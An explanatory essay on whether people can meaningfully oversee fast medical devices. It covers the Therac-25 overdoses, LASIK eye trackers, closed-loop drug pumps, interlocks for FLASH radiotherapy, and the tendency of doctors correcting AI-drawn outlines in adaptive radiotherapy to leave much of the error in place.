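A radiation treatment might deliver 200 monitor units (the machine's count of radiation) in one minute. If the patient slides out of position, a therapist who is waiting for the movement can end the beam in about 0.6 seconds, after 2 more units, or 1% of the session. A therapist who is looking at another screen and takes 15 seconds to notice lets 50 units through. An alarm would greatly help the second therapist.

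If a fault ends by itself after a time *T*, a stop with a total delay of *D* prevents a share 1 − *D*/*T* of the harm, or none if *D* is longer than *T*. A stop with a delay of 0.6 seconds prevents 99% of the harm from a fault that lasts a minute, 90% for six seconds, 40% for one second and none for 0.3 seconds. The rate of harm doesn't affect this share, but it determines how much the remaining harm matters, since 1% of a massive overdose may be significant even though 1% of an ordinary session is trivial.

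Injuries do not always increase in proportion to the dose, so these figures are only a guide. Either way, a stop cannot undo the dose that tissue has already absorbed.

### The Therac-25

The best-documented failures to stop a device involve the Therac-25, a computer-controlled accelerator made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Hospitals had only 11 of the machines.

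The Therac-25 could treat with electrons or with x-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current, because a metal target and a filter in the beam's path absorbed much of its strength. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the x-ray current came on with the turntable in another position, a narrow and extremely intense beam reached the patient. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe operation. In the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software for this protection.

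On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was preparing a man for electron treatment of his upper back. She typed "x" for x-rays out of habit, noticed, and changed it to "e". The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it did not detect changes that an operator began and finished during that time. The turntable therefore moved to the electron position while the beam kept its x-ray settings. The screen displayed "beam ready". She started the beam, and a moment later the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54".

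The prescription was 180 rads, or 1.8 Gy. Later simulations put the dose at 165 to 250 Gy in less than a second, over an area about 1 cm across. Even if the beam had taken the whole second, the patient would have received his prescribed dose within about 11 milliseconds. The automatic shutdown was also too slow, because it needed three high readings in a row, which took 300 milliseconds. Clinics that reproduced the fault measured very different doses, because the software started the beam at different pulse rates on different machines and so the number of pulses delivered in those 300 milliseconds varied.

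Then the operator pressed "P", for "proceed". A sheet on the side of the machine described Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant that the dose was either too high or too low. The radiation had saturated the detectors, causing a falsely low reading, so the screen showed only 6 of the 202 monitor units she had requested and the dose appeared too low. The machine also classed the event as a "pause", a minor interruption that she could clear with one key, rather than a "suspend", which required a full reset.

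Such pauses were common. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to them and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the second burst came. The operator did not know, because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She found out when he pounded on the door. He died of complications five months later.

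The broken monitors made no difference to the first burst. Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and by then the intercom worked. She heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, and rushed into the room. He had received one burst, and it killed him within three weeks. Working monitors at the first accident might have spared the first patient the second burst, but no one can say whether he would have lived.

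In four of the six accidents, Leveson and Turner could establish how often the beam came on:

| Accident | What the console showed | Times the beam came on | Estimated dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, July 1985 | "No dose" | 5 | 130–170 Gy |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 6 of 202 monitor units | 2 | 165–250 Gy in under a second |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Malfunction 54 | 1 | About 250 Gy, from AECL's test |
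| Yakima, January 1987 | No dose from the treatment beam | 2 | 80–100 Gy |

At Hamilton, Ontario, the machine shut itself down after five seconds, and the operator followed standard procedure by pressing "P" to resume treatment. The patient received five exposures. If they were equal, four-fifths of the dose came after the first shutdown. At Yakima, Washington, a different software error left the turntable in the wrong position. The patient should have received less than 1 Gy in total, but he received an estimated 40 to 50 Gy from each of two exposures. About half the overdose therefore came after a restart.

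The Yakima exposure also lasted five or six seconds before the machine cut it off, long enough for a person to interrupt, but the operator had no reason to because the console showed no dose. Under the test for meaningful oversight, the operators at both sites had the means and authority to stop the machine throughout. They lacked the time to prevent the first burst at Tyler and the information they needed at Yakima, where they may have had enough time.

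A comparison with the Therac-20 suggests that independent protective circuits would have prevented the deaths in Texas. The Therac-20's software contained the same editing error, but its circuits kept the beam from turning on without anyone having to react. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students used the machine, and the physicist Frank Borger eventually traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings.

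Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a single cause. They also point to poor software engineering, unrealistic risk estimates and AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries. Their account correctly explains why the accidents happened and kept happening, but an operator could have done little about these problems from the console.

### A laser that checks before each pulse

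Laser eye surgery also happens too fast for a person to correct, but it has much better ways of stopping. In LASIK, the surgeon lifts a thin flap of the cornea and uses an ultraviolet laser to reshape the tissue underneath. The patient is awake and the eye moves. *A novel scale for anxiety-related fixation instability during laser in situ keratomileusis* (Abdelmotaal, Mostafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the speed of this movement as around 150 mm per second at the cornea.

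One study examined 2,435 eyes treated with the WaveLight EX500, an eye surgery laser whose eye tracker has a latency as short as 2.5 milliseconds. In that time, a fast-moving eye travels less than 0.4 mm, which is under half the width of the laser spot. The camera takes an image, the software finds the eye, and the next image confirms its position before the laser fires a pulse. The shutdown on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, by contrast, counted high readings after the dangerous beam was already on. The EX500 can fire 500 pulses a second, and it divides the treatment into hundreds or thousands of small pulses, so a single misplaced one does little harm.

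Some eye trackers lack that confirmation. According to *Eye-Tracker-Guided Non-Mechanical Excimer Laser Assisted Penetrating Keratoplasty*, open-loop systems do not account for any eye movement that occurs while they capture and process the image.

The surgeon has a hold-to-run control, a foot pedal that starts the laser when pressed and interrupts it when released, according to Alcon's *WaveLight EX500 Addendum Procedure Manual INNOVEYES Treatments* (2025). If the surgeon needs 0.6 seconds to respond, as the therapist did with the radiotherapy beam, the laser fires another 300 pulses. That is about 6% of the median treatment in the study, which lasted 10 or 11 seconds. The surgeon's response is therefore too slow for a darting eye, but the pedal is useful against slower problems that the tracker does not measure, such as fluid running towards the treated area, which shields the tissue from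 the laser and leaves an uneven surface.

The tracker cannot follow a pupil narrower than 1.5 mm or wider than 8.0 mm, and a shadow over its infrared lights can interfere with finding the pupil. It can also accurately follow the wrong point. *Centration axis in refractive surgery* notes that tracking alone cannot ensure good centring, partly because the centre of the pupil can shift as the pupil widens. The patient still has to look steadily at the target light. Some systems also do not correct for rotation of the eye. Pajic, Cvejic and colleagues (2017), in *Excimer Laser Surgery*, compared patients whose tracker corrected for rotation with those whose tracker followed only sideways and up-and-down movement, and found significant differences between the groups.

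A surgeon is unlikely to spot a slightly rotated eye in ten seconds of treatment. Alcon's manual has the surgeon align the patient's head before treatment, using a projected cross, and calls this alignment essential for treating astigmatism along the right axis.

Stopping is easy because the rest of the treatment can wait. The system stores its progress and resumes the pattern exactly where it left off, even if the surgeon has ended the session. At least half the patients whom Abdelmotaal and colleagues studied had no break in treatment, but some had as many as eight. Interruptions still carry some risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved this use of the laser in March 2025, and its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) lists treatment interruption and off-centre treatment among the possible complications of LASIK.

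### When stopping is the hazard

Some patients cannot wait. A person whose muscles a drug has paralysed for surgery cannot breathe if the ventilator stops. If an anaesthetic pump stops, the patient may wake during the operation. A patient who depends on a short-acting drug to hold up their blood pressure may deteriorate within minutes of the pump stopping. For such devices, the relation needs a second term:

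total harm = (rate of harm from the fault × time before the stop) + (rate of harm without treatment × time off)

Stopping a radiotherapy beam does almost no harm for at least a few minutes. Stopping a ventilator can easily do more harm than letting the fault continue, and in that case an emergency stop that cuts the power is the wrong response to most faults. With a drug pump, an overdose already in the body continues to act after the pump stops.

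Designers therefore give these devices a fallback mode, which they enter when they detect a fault and stop automatic control. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a set of non-binding recommendations to manufacturers, describes a drug pump whose sensor comes loose. The pump alerts the user and switches to open-loop delivery, continuing at a preset level without adjusting to the patient. Designers can also set limits that apply regardless of what the controller calculates. For example, a machine that mixes oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, about the proportion in air.

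A preset dose is safe only while the patient's condition stays roughly the same. If the patient starts bleeding heavily, a rate that was right ten minutes ago may be badly wrong. So the fallback mode only gives a person time to take over, and somebody has to be available to do it. The FDA recommends that manufacturers allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. They should also test whether users can perform the task.

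Taking over from a closed-loop device is harder than pressing a button. The device may have kept the patient's blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, so the alarm on the patient monitor never sounded. A nurse who sees only the current pressure would not know how ill the patient had become. The guidance therefore calls for the device to display how much drug it has delivered, the history of the patient's vital signs, why it changed mode and how to fix the problem.

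### What an unnecessary stop costs

Even where stopping is safe, staff cannot stop for everything. Suppose that stopping during a real fault prevents harm *B*, that an unnecessary stop costs *C*, and that the chance of the fault being real is *p*. Stopping is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a necessary stop prevents 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary one causes, a 1% chance that the stop is needed is enough to justify it. This favours a stop that triggers very easily for a radiotherapy beam and one that requires much stronger evidence for a ventilator, where an unnecessary stop can do more harm.

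The calculation is too simple because it treats each stop as a separate event. Frequent false stops lead people to expect that the next one is probably false too. Therac-25 operators had learned from long experience that a pause meant inconvenience. Letting them clear each stop with a single key reduced the delay from false stops, but it made real stops dangerous because operators could clear those just as easily.

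In radiotherapy, a stop can also leave a session partly delivered, and how much this matters depends on the schedule. In a course of 48 Gy over four equal sessions, stopping halfway through one leaves 6 Gy of that session undelivered, an eighth of the whole course. In a course of 30 equal sessions, half a session is less than 2%. If the machine was treating from a series of angles, the missing dose has to come from the remaining angles, because spreading it over all of them would give the right total but not reproduce the plan. If the patient has moved, staff have to position them again before continuing.

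Operators need a reliable record of what the machine has delivered to use a stop control safely. The Therac-25's "P" key resumed treatment with the earlier settings, which made sense for completing a partly delivered fraction. At Tyler, the machine displayed 6 units delivered out of 202, and continuing would have been reasonable if that figure had been correct. At the hospital in Marietta, Georgia, where the first accident happened, the machine's printout was switched off, so investigators had no paper record of the treatment.

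### Restarting

A stop control works when people can see the fault in time to act, the patient is safe with the device stopped, and nobody restarts it without good reason. A Therac-25 patient was safe once the beam was off. AECL's final correction plan for the machine, issued in July 1987 after long exchanges with the FDA and the hospitals, addressed the other conditions.

To make faults visible, AECL replaced the numbered malfunctions with meaningful messages and added a sensor that showed operators the turntable's position. Because operators had too little time to react, it also added a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. The plan also included a hold-to-run foot switch, which guarded against unwanted movement of the machine's parts but did not control the beam.

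Restarting was deliberately made slower. Any dose-related interruption now suspended treatment, and the operator had to re-enter all the settings. In November 1985, before the Tyler accidents, Canada's radiation regulator had already told AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment. AECL instead cut the number of permitted restarts from five to three.

Re-entering the settings gives the operator time to think and makes the restart less automatic, but the operator still doesn't know why the machine stopped. If a hidden fault remains, the same prescription may produce the same result. At Tyler, people with far more time and expertise than an operator also returned the machine to use without finding the fault. The hospital took it out of use the day after the first accident, and two AECL engineers spent a day testing it but couldn't reproduce the fault. They suggested an electrical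 problem. An independent firm looked for one and found none, and the hospital's physicist confirmed that the machine's calibration was correct. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and the second patient received his fatal dose on 11 April.

This time the physicist, Fritz Hager, immediately took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to reproduce it at will, and AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them about the speed.

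## What is left to oversee when the whole dose takes less than a second?

A fault made the Therac-25 deliver a massive dose in less than a second. FLASH radiotherapy uses comparable dose rates on purpose. The treatment ends before a person could react, so nobody can oversee the beam once it is on, and automatic circuits have to end the delivery. People control the treatment through the decisions they make beforehand and the checks they do afterwards.

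*Development and evaluation of an in vivo dose‐based monitoring system* (DeFrancisco, Richeson and colleagues, 2026) gives 40 Gy per second as the minimum dose rate for FLASH radiotherapy, compared with about 0.03 Gy per second in conventional treatment. A dose of 8 Gy takes almost four and a half minutes at the conventional rate and a fifth of a second at 40 Gy per second.

Researchers want this speed because, in animal studies, very fast radiation has damaged healthy tissue less than the same dose given slowly, while controlling tumours about as well. No one knows why this "FLASH effect" occurs. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2026) count more than a dozen hypotheses, none definitively validated, in *Expert consensus on clinical trial design guidelines for FLASH radiotherapy*, a statement by Chinese specialists.

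### Human trials in 2026

In 2019, doctors in Lausanne reported treating the first FLASH radiotherapy patient, who had a skin lymphoma, with 15 Gy in 90 milliseconds. The tumour disappeared with only mild skin damage. A comparable lesion treated with conventional radiotherapy had similar results over two years, according to *Harnessing the sparing effect of FLASH-RT*, a 2026 review.

FAST-01, the first trial with protons, treated ten patients with painful bone tumours in the limbs. Each treated site received 8 Gy at 51 to 60 Gy per second. Healio's *First-in-human study of proton FLASH radiotherapy produces ‘very promising’ results* (2022) reports that six of the 12 sites were free of pain after three months. FAST-02 gave the same dose to ten patients with tumours in the bones of the chest. Six of the eight patients with pain scores at three months reported complete relief, according to the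 radiology news site AuntMinnie. Neither trial had a comparison group.

In Lausanne, the IMPulse trial gave ten patients with melanoma in the skin single doses of 22 to 28 Gy. None of these doses proved intolerable within four weeks, but recruitment was too slow to test the higher doses planned. *Ultra-high-dose-rate pulsed irradiation and the conditional FLASH effect*, a review from October 2026, concludes that the results support short-term tolerability but do not establish lasting protection of healthy tissue. Another Lausanne trial, planned for 60 patients with skin cancer, directly compares FLASH with conventional treatment.

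The newest trial, which Penn Medicine (2026) announced in October, involves a part of the body that is harder to treat. Ten patients whose head and neck cancer has returned after radiotherapy will each receive five sessions, each lasting less than a second. The first patient had been treated by 21 October, according to *Premier patient traité dans le cadre de l’essai clinique C-FLASH-01 sur ConformalFLASH®* (2026), a statement from the manufacturer, IBA.

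### Why a stop button cannot help

The therapist who ended a conventional beam by hand took about 0.6 seconds. In that time, a conventional beam delivers about 0.02 Gy, and a beam of 40 Gy per second delivers 24 Gy. If the faster machine works properly, an 8 Gy treatment will finish 0.4 seconds before the therapist could stop it. If the machine fails to stop the beam, the patient will have received three times the intended dose by the time the therapist does.

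DeFrancisco and colleagues assume a faster reaction time of 0.3 seconds and still calculate an extra dose of 12 Gy. They call emergency stop buttons ineffective for FLASH. Many FLASH machines operate well above the minimum dose rate, and the extra dose rises in proportion to the rate.

Stopping early is also riskier here than in conventional radiotherapy, where it does little harm. A pause may remove the protective effect, so healthy tissue could receive a large dose without it. A false alarm therefore does more harm, and the hospital needs to decide in advance how to treat a patient who has received only part of the dose.

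### Three ways to end a 30-millisecond treatment

A team at Lund University in Sweden built a replacement for the operator's hand. Konradsson, Wahlqvist and colleagues (2024), in *Beam control system and output fine-tuning for safe and precise delivery*, describe how they fitted it to a hospital accelerator that they had converted to FLASH. The machine produces 200 pulses of electrons a second. Each pulse lasts 3.5 microseconds and delivers up to about 0.9 Gy with the detector in place. A small computer lets the pulses through until one of three conditions is met:

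1. A monitor detector in the beam's path has measured the preset dose. The computer adds up the dose after every pulse.
2. A diode at the edge of the beam has counted the preset number of pulses.
3. A timer has run out. Seven pulses at 200 a second have six gaps of 5 milliseconds between them, so the timer for a seven-pulse treatment ends it after 30 milliseconds.

The team disabled the sensors in turn to check that each of the three safeguards worked without the others. Each one ended all ten of its test deliveries correctly.

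Conventional accelerators also have a backup timer, which ends the treatment if the two dose monitors fail. A timer that runs five seconds too long adds only 0.15 Gy at the conventional rate, but 200 Gy at 40 Gy per second. Some timers also cannot be set short enough. The one on DeFrancisco and colleagues' accelerator cannot be set below 0.6 seconds, and in that time their FLASH beam, at about 127 Gy per second, would deliver 76 Gy.

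The Lund results are encouraging, but ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. The researchers call the test an initial safety assessment and say it does not prove clinical reliability. They have better evidence for the pulse counter, which had not failed in more than 1,000 exposures.

The three safeguards are also not fully independent, because they all act through the same computer and the same optocoupler, an electronic switch that uses light to pass on a signal. The tests simulated sensor failures but not failures of these shared parts.

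Like the Therac-25's saturated detectors, the Lund monitor detector can give a falsely low reading if uncorrected. It is a gas-filled chamber that collects the electric charge that radiation releases, and at FLASH dose rates much of that charge recombines before the chamber can collect it. The team raised the voltage and applied a mathematical correction. The corrected readings differed from the dose on radiation-sensitive film by 3% on average.

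### Faster circuits and stronger pulses

Two American teams published further tests in June 2026. At MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, Connell, Esplen and colleagues (*Development and validation of a novel pulse optimization and beam control system*, 2026) measured a delay of 57 microseconds between the last pulse and the signal to turn off the beam. At Virginia Commonwealth University, DeFrancisco and colleagues adapted a commercial detector that can sit on the patient's skin and pause the beam independently of the accelerator's own dose monitors. Pausing the beam took up to 11 milliseconds.

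The table compares these delays with those of a person and of a camera system that switches a conventional beam off automatically.

| What responds | Delay | Dose during the delay at 0.03 Gy/s | Dose during the delay at 40 Gy/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist, timed by Li and colleagues | 600 ms | 0.02 Gy | 24 Gy |
| Catalyst camera system, timed by Yao and colleagues | 98 ms | 0.003 Gy | 3.9 Gy |
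| Skin detector, DeFrancisco and colleagues | Up to 11 ms | Under 0.001 Gy | Up to 0.4 Gy |
| Control circuit, Connell and colleagues | 0.057 ms | Under 0.001 Gy | 0.002 Gy |

The camera system is fast enough for conventional radiotherapy, but here it would let through almost half of an 8 Gy treatment.

The last row makes the problem look more solved than it is, because electron machines like these deliver the dose in pulses. Connell and colleagues' circuit has plenty of time to act between pulses, but it cannot cut a pulse short, because each one lasts only a few microseconds. Their accelerator can deliver up to 16.25 Gy in one pulse, twice the whole dose in the FAST trials. Even if the circuit works perfectly, it can stop the beam only after a wrong pulse has been delivered.

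One approach is to tune the machine before any radiation reaches the patient. Software adjusts the accelerator while an electronic gate holds the beam back, and opens the gate only when the settings are right. This cut the variation among the first five pulses from 27% to less than 0.5%.

In 6 of 246 deliveries at the highest pulse rate, an extra pulse escaped after the circuit had closed the gate. No extra pulses escaped at lower rates. Each delivery was supposed to have ten pulses, so the extra one would mean an overdose of about 10%. The team blames a slow optocoupler, a type of part that all three Lund safeguards use, and plans to replace it.

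Counting pulses also doesn't reveal changes in their strength. DeFrancisco and colleagues found that a change of less than one degree in the reading for their accelerator's cooling water could alter the beam's output by more than 50 Gy per second. Fifteen pulses might then deliver 5 Gy on one occasion and 7.5 Gy on another, even though the counter was correct both times. Only a dose measurement can detect pulses that are too strong, because pulse counters and timers, including the Lund timer, can detect only that a beam has run too long.

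Their skin detector measures dose roughly. For requested doses between 2 and 15 Gy, the average error was as much as 1.45 Gy, which would be serious in a 2 Gy treatment but more tolerable in a 15 Gy one. They propose it as an extra safeguard against gross errors and advise against using it as the main control.

### Has anyone answered the 2022 warning?

*A roadmap to clinical trials for FLASH* (Taylor, Moran and colleagues, 2022) warned that no public test data showed a commercial system stopping a FLASH dose quickly enough. It also noted that the dose monitor for the first Lausanne patient was not connected to a device that could stop the beam, so the monitor could record an error but not limit it.

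The later tests show that electronics can end a FLASH delivery within milliseconds. However, the Lund, Texas and Virginia teams all used converted accelerators. The two American machines had been decommissioned, and the researchers had disabled or overridden some of their original interlocks. A hospital therefore can't infer from these results whether a commercial FLASH machine will stop in time.

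The FEATHER trial at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland treats pet cats with mouth cancer. It randomly assigns them to FLASH or slower proton treatment, with three daily sessions of 11 Gy in either case. *Quality assurance and reporting for FLASH clinical trials* (Colizzi, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's safety procedures. The machine treated people from 1996 to 2018, and the team judged its chain of interlocks fast enough for FLASH. They kept the dose limits and changed only the maximum time that the beam may spend on one spot.

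No interlock had interrupted a treatment when Colizzi and colleagues published their paper. This suggests that the machine is stable, but it also means that the interlocks had not yet had to stop a real overdose. The researchers say that current safety recommendations are inadequate for such high dose rates.

### Does a short treatment leave less to correct?

Speed also removes one of the main reasons for intervening, which is that the patient moves during treatment. A lung tumour that moves back and forth over 20 mm every four seconds travels no more than about 3 mm in a fifth of a second, and about half a millimetre in 30 milliseconds. A patient has almost no time to cough or slide down the couch. DeFrancisco and colleagues count this among the advantages of FLASH, and they are right about movement during the treatment.

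The tumour still has to be in the right place when the beam comes on. A conventional treatment lasts many breaths, so one badly timed moment has little effect on the total dose, but a FLASH treatment that starts at the wrong moment can miss with the entire dose. With the same tumour, a beam aimed at the middle of its motion could be 10 mm off. Taylor and colleagues expect that imaging will have to follow the target and trigger the beam. The trigger's delay then becomes an aiming error, as it does with a tracking beam.

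Wider margins would give some protection. Taylor and colleagues suggest that FLASH might make them acceptable by doing less damage to healthy tissue, as long as doctors do not also raise the dose. Trials have not yet confirmed this protective effect in people.

A short treatment does not prevent errors caused by a faulty plan or machine. Luo and colleagues warn that an error from equipment, planning or patient movement may be "instantaneously and irreversibly 'locked' into the patient". A conventional dose cannot be undone either, but an error in it usually builds up slowly enough for someone to limit it. Patients in the FAST trials also had no later session in which staff could compensate for an error.

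### What people still decide

The choice of patient matters more when nobody can intervene later. Luo and colleagues recommend excluding people who cannot keep still, people whose tumour lies against a sensitive organ that the beam cannot avoid, and people who have already had full-dose radiotherapy at the same site. The Penn trial, however, has chosen patients whose cancer came back after radiotherapy, because they have few other options and repeating conventional treatment is gruelling. Doctors can reasonably disagree about that trade-off, and an interlock cannot make the decision for them.

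People also choose the dose, and that choice could injure a patient even if the machine works perfectly and the monitors show a correct delivery. FLASH schedules generally use large doses per session on the assumption that healthy tissue will tolerate them. Taylor and colleagues point out that if the protective effect is absent in a particular patient, that patient may have received a larger dose in one session than they otherwise would have.

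In the FEATHER trial, most of the checking happens before the animal is on the table. In the week before a new patient's first treatment, physicists deliver the planned beam to a measuring device. They check that the beam is within 2 mm of its intended position and that the dose is within 5% of the plan, and make corrections if necessary. They also confirm that the dose rate exceeds 40 Gy per second. On the day, they repeat the beam measurements, recalibrate the dose monitor and test the interlocks. Some of these checks would be worthwhile at any dose rate, but here staff cannot make up for a missed check by watching the treatment.

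Someone then has to position the patient and give the order to fire. In conventional treatment, the radiographer can still interrupt the beam after giving that order. In FLASH, the order commits the patient to the whole session's dose, so the person giving it is more firmly in the loop than a radiographer who starts a tracking beam. But if an image triggers the beam, the person only arms the machine, and software determines when it fires. The useful time to object is before arming the machine, while the patient is in view and staff can still delay the treatment.

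Nobody can watch a dose this short as it is delivered, so staff have to rely on records to check it afterwards. The Lund system displays the dose, the number of pulses, the duration and which of its three safeguards stopped the beam. If the timer stopped it, staff know that both sensors may have failed, even if the dose was right. FEATHER records the readings from its two dose monitors and the position of the beam 1,000 times a second, or about 200 times while any one point receives its dose. In a test, the team used these records to reconstruct the dose at the reference point, and the result was within 2% of the measured dose.

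When three sessions take place on consecutive days, such a review can reveal a problem before the next session, but it cannot show whether healthy tissue will develop damage later. Luo and colleagues recommend following patients in the larger trials for at least two to three years to look for late damage. Radiation can also cause new cancers five to ten years or more after treatment.

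## What does approving a treatment plan settle, and what does it leave open?

Approving a plan settles what dose the patient should receive and where, given the anatomy on one scan. It leaves open whether the outlines on that scan are right, whether the patient still matches the scan when the beam comes on, and whether the machine has received the plan the doctor signed. Tracking also leaves the exact beam shapes open, because the machine must depart from the approved shapes to follow a tumour.

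### From a plan to a rule

The medical part of a plan consists of the outline of the target, the margin around it, the prescribed dose and the limits for healthy organs. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) gives a set of instructions for prostate cancer. The median dose in the target, including its margin, must be within 1% of 60 Gy, and 98% of that volume must receive at least 57 Gy. No more than 15% of the rectum may receive 56 Gy. The margin is 4 mm at the back, next to the rectum, and 6 mm in every other direction.

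The other part is mechanical. It lists the beam angles, the positions of the leaves and the number of monitor units, and for a fixed beam it describes everything the machine will do. For a tracking beam it is only a starting point. If *L*(*m*) stands for the planned leaf positions after the machine has delivered *m* monitor units, a tracking machine sends the leaves to

*L*(*m*) + *P*(*d*)

where *d* is the target's displacement from its planned position and *P* converts that displacement into a shift as seen along the beam.

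The doctor can inspect *L* beforehand, but nobody knows *d* until the beam is on. Approving a tracked treatment therefore means approving *L* together with the rule for shifting it and the limits on the shift. The Swedish team set a 20 mm limit for the prostate, so the doctor's approval covered any smaller displacement in any direction, although no one had looked at the dose for most of those positions.

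This is reasonable to sign if physicists have tested the rule, but the rule protects the target better than the tissue around it. If the prostate moves 5 mm towards the rectum, the beam does too, and the rectal wall may not have moved out of its path. The approved figure for the rectum was based on the planned position. The Swedish limits apply to positions and to the model's estimated error, so the machine does not enforce the 15% or any similar figure while it is tracking.

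### A new plan while the patient waits

Online adaptive radiotherapy deals with a slower kind of change. Bladders fill, bowels shift and tumours shrink between one session and the next, so staff make a new plan from that day's images. On the Ethos, one of the main machines for this, each course starts from an approved "reference plan", as *A review of online adaptive radiation therapy* explains. A session then goes roughly as follows:

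1. A radiographer positions the patient, takes a CT scan with the treatment machine, checks the image and starts the automatic contouring.
2. Software outlines the organs that influence the target's shape, such as the bladder and rectum. A doctor reviews the outlines and corrects them.
3. The software uses the corrected organs to warp the target's outline from the planning scan onto the new scan. The doctor reviews that too.
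4. The software calculates the dose that the old plan would give to today's anatomy and optimises a new plan. Staff choose between them.
5. A separate program recalculates the dose of the chosen plan as a check.
6. The responsible staff approve the plan. Many teams take a second scan to see whether anything has moved, and then they treat.

An ordinary session with image guidance takes about ten minutes, and online adaptation can add 20 to 50, according to Kalinauskaite, Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) in *Online Radiotherapy*, a German review. More recent reports describe shorter sessions. Malygina, Palm and Hecht (2026) report on 1,366 prostate sessions at a university hospital in Homburg, Germany. By the end of the study the median time from entering the room to leaving it was 23 minutes, and 93% of sessions took half an hour or less. Physics World's *Evo CT-Linac eases access to online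 adaptive radiation therapy* gives 17 minutes for a Berlin clinic, up from 12 without adaptation, and 19 for a hospital in Utrecht that had delivered only about 30 such sessions. Treatments on machines with MRI scanners can take much longer, averaging 53 minutes in one study of oesophageal cancer.

At Homburg, an average of ten minutes passed between the start of the scan and the end of the contour corrections, and the doctor's work was a small share of that. The rest went to taking the scan, running the software and waiting for the doctor, whom the radiographer calls by radio. Doctors drew the back wall of the rectum by hand for the first 214 sessions. Automating that outline saved the most time, cutting the average from 16 minutes to 10.5.

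Speed matters because a new plan fits the patient as they were when the scan was taken, and the bladder keeps filling and the prostate keeps drifting while the plan is corrected, optimised and checked. A doctor who spends longer on the outlines can match them more closely to the scan, but the scan is further out of date by the time they finish.

In principle, staff can still reject the new plan. The Utrecht team can fall back on a simple shift of the couch "up until the last second". Staff at Homburg used the old plan in only 7 of 1,380 sessions. Either the new plan was nearly always better or the choice had become a formality, and we can't tell which from the count. Other hospitals use the option more. In a trial of MR-guided treatment for pancreatic cancer, for example, 7% of sessions went ahead without adaptation.

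The evidence that patients benefit is early. Kalinauskaite and colleagues found no published phase 3 trial of online adaptation. In preliminary results from a randomised phase 2 trial in head and neck cancer, 8% of patients in the adaptive group had moderate or worse skin reactions, compared with 31% in the standard group. The adaptive group also had smaller margins (1–2 mm instead of 5 mm), so their treatment depended more on accurate outlines.

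### Correcting an automatic outline

Doctors do not fully correct the algorithms' outlines. The best evidence is *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen physicians at a hospital in Essen corrected target outlines for bladder cancer, working from pairs of scans as they would in the clinic. Over several weeks, each physician saw the same anatomy three times, each time with an outline from a different algorithm, without knowing which algorithm had drawn it. The researchers measured how far 13 test segments of the corrected outlines were from the true position, which they had established from nearby landmarks such as bone.

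If the doctors had been correcting freely, the starting outline would not have mattered. It did. In 151 of 169 comparisons between the two main algorithms, the segment that started further from the truth also ended further from it. On average

error after correction ≈ 0.70 × error before correction

so a 10 mm error became a 7 mm one. The most effective physician left 43% of the error in place, and the least effective left all of it. Difficult images cannot explain the pattern, because the same physician was looking at the same scan each time.

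The researchers chose hard cases, segments where the two algorithms differed by more than 5 mm, and all the physicians came from one hospital. Errors that fall in different places from day to day will also partly average out over a course of treatment. Even so, after correction, 23% of the test volumes would still have received less than 95% of the intended dose with a 3 mm margin, by the team's measure, compared with 8% with a 7 mm margin. A hospital that adopts online adaptation to shrink its margins therefore has to keep them wide enough to cover the errors its doctors will approve.

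Agreement between two doctors does not show that an outline is right. In Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues' *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (2025), two oncologists outlined 15 patients' prostates by hand and later edited automatic outlines of the same patients. The overlap between the two doctors' outlines rose from 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match, largely because both had started from the same automatic outlines. But measured against the consensus of an expert panel, the edited outlines of the target and rectum were generally no better than the hand-drawn ones. Still, when planners made a new plan for each set of outlines, the doses did not differ in a way that mattered clinically.

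None of these experiments varied the time available, but a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), did. Specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In about 7% of 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. Time pressure left that rate unchanged but appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The numbers are small, and assessing a tissue slide differs from assessing a pelvis, so this is only weak evidence of what happens at a treatment console with a patient on the couch.

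Anette Houweling, a physicist at Utrecht, expects that within a few years the user will "just sign off the autocontours and plan in one". This would save minutes, but it would merge checking the outlines, the step that doctors seem to do worst, with checking the plan. The plan check cannot reveal a mistake in the outlines, because the software optimises the new plan for whatever outlines it has. A good dose distribution looks the same on the screen whether or not the target is in the right place.

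### Who should decide at the console

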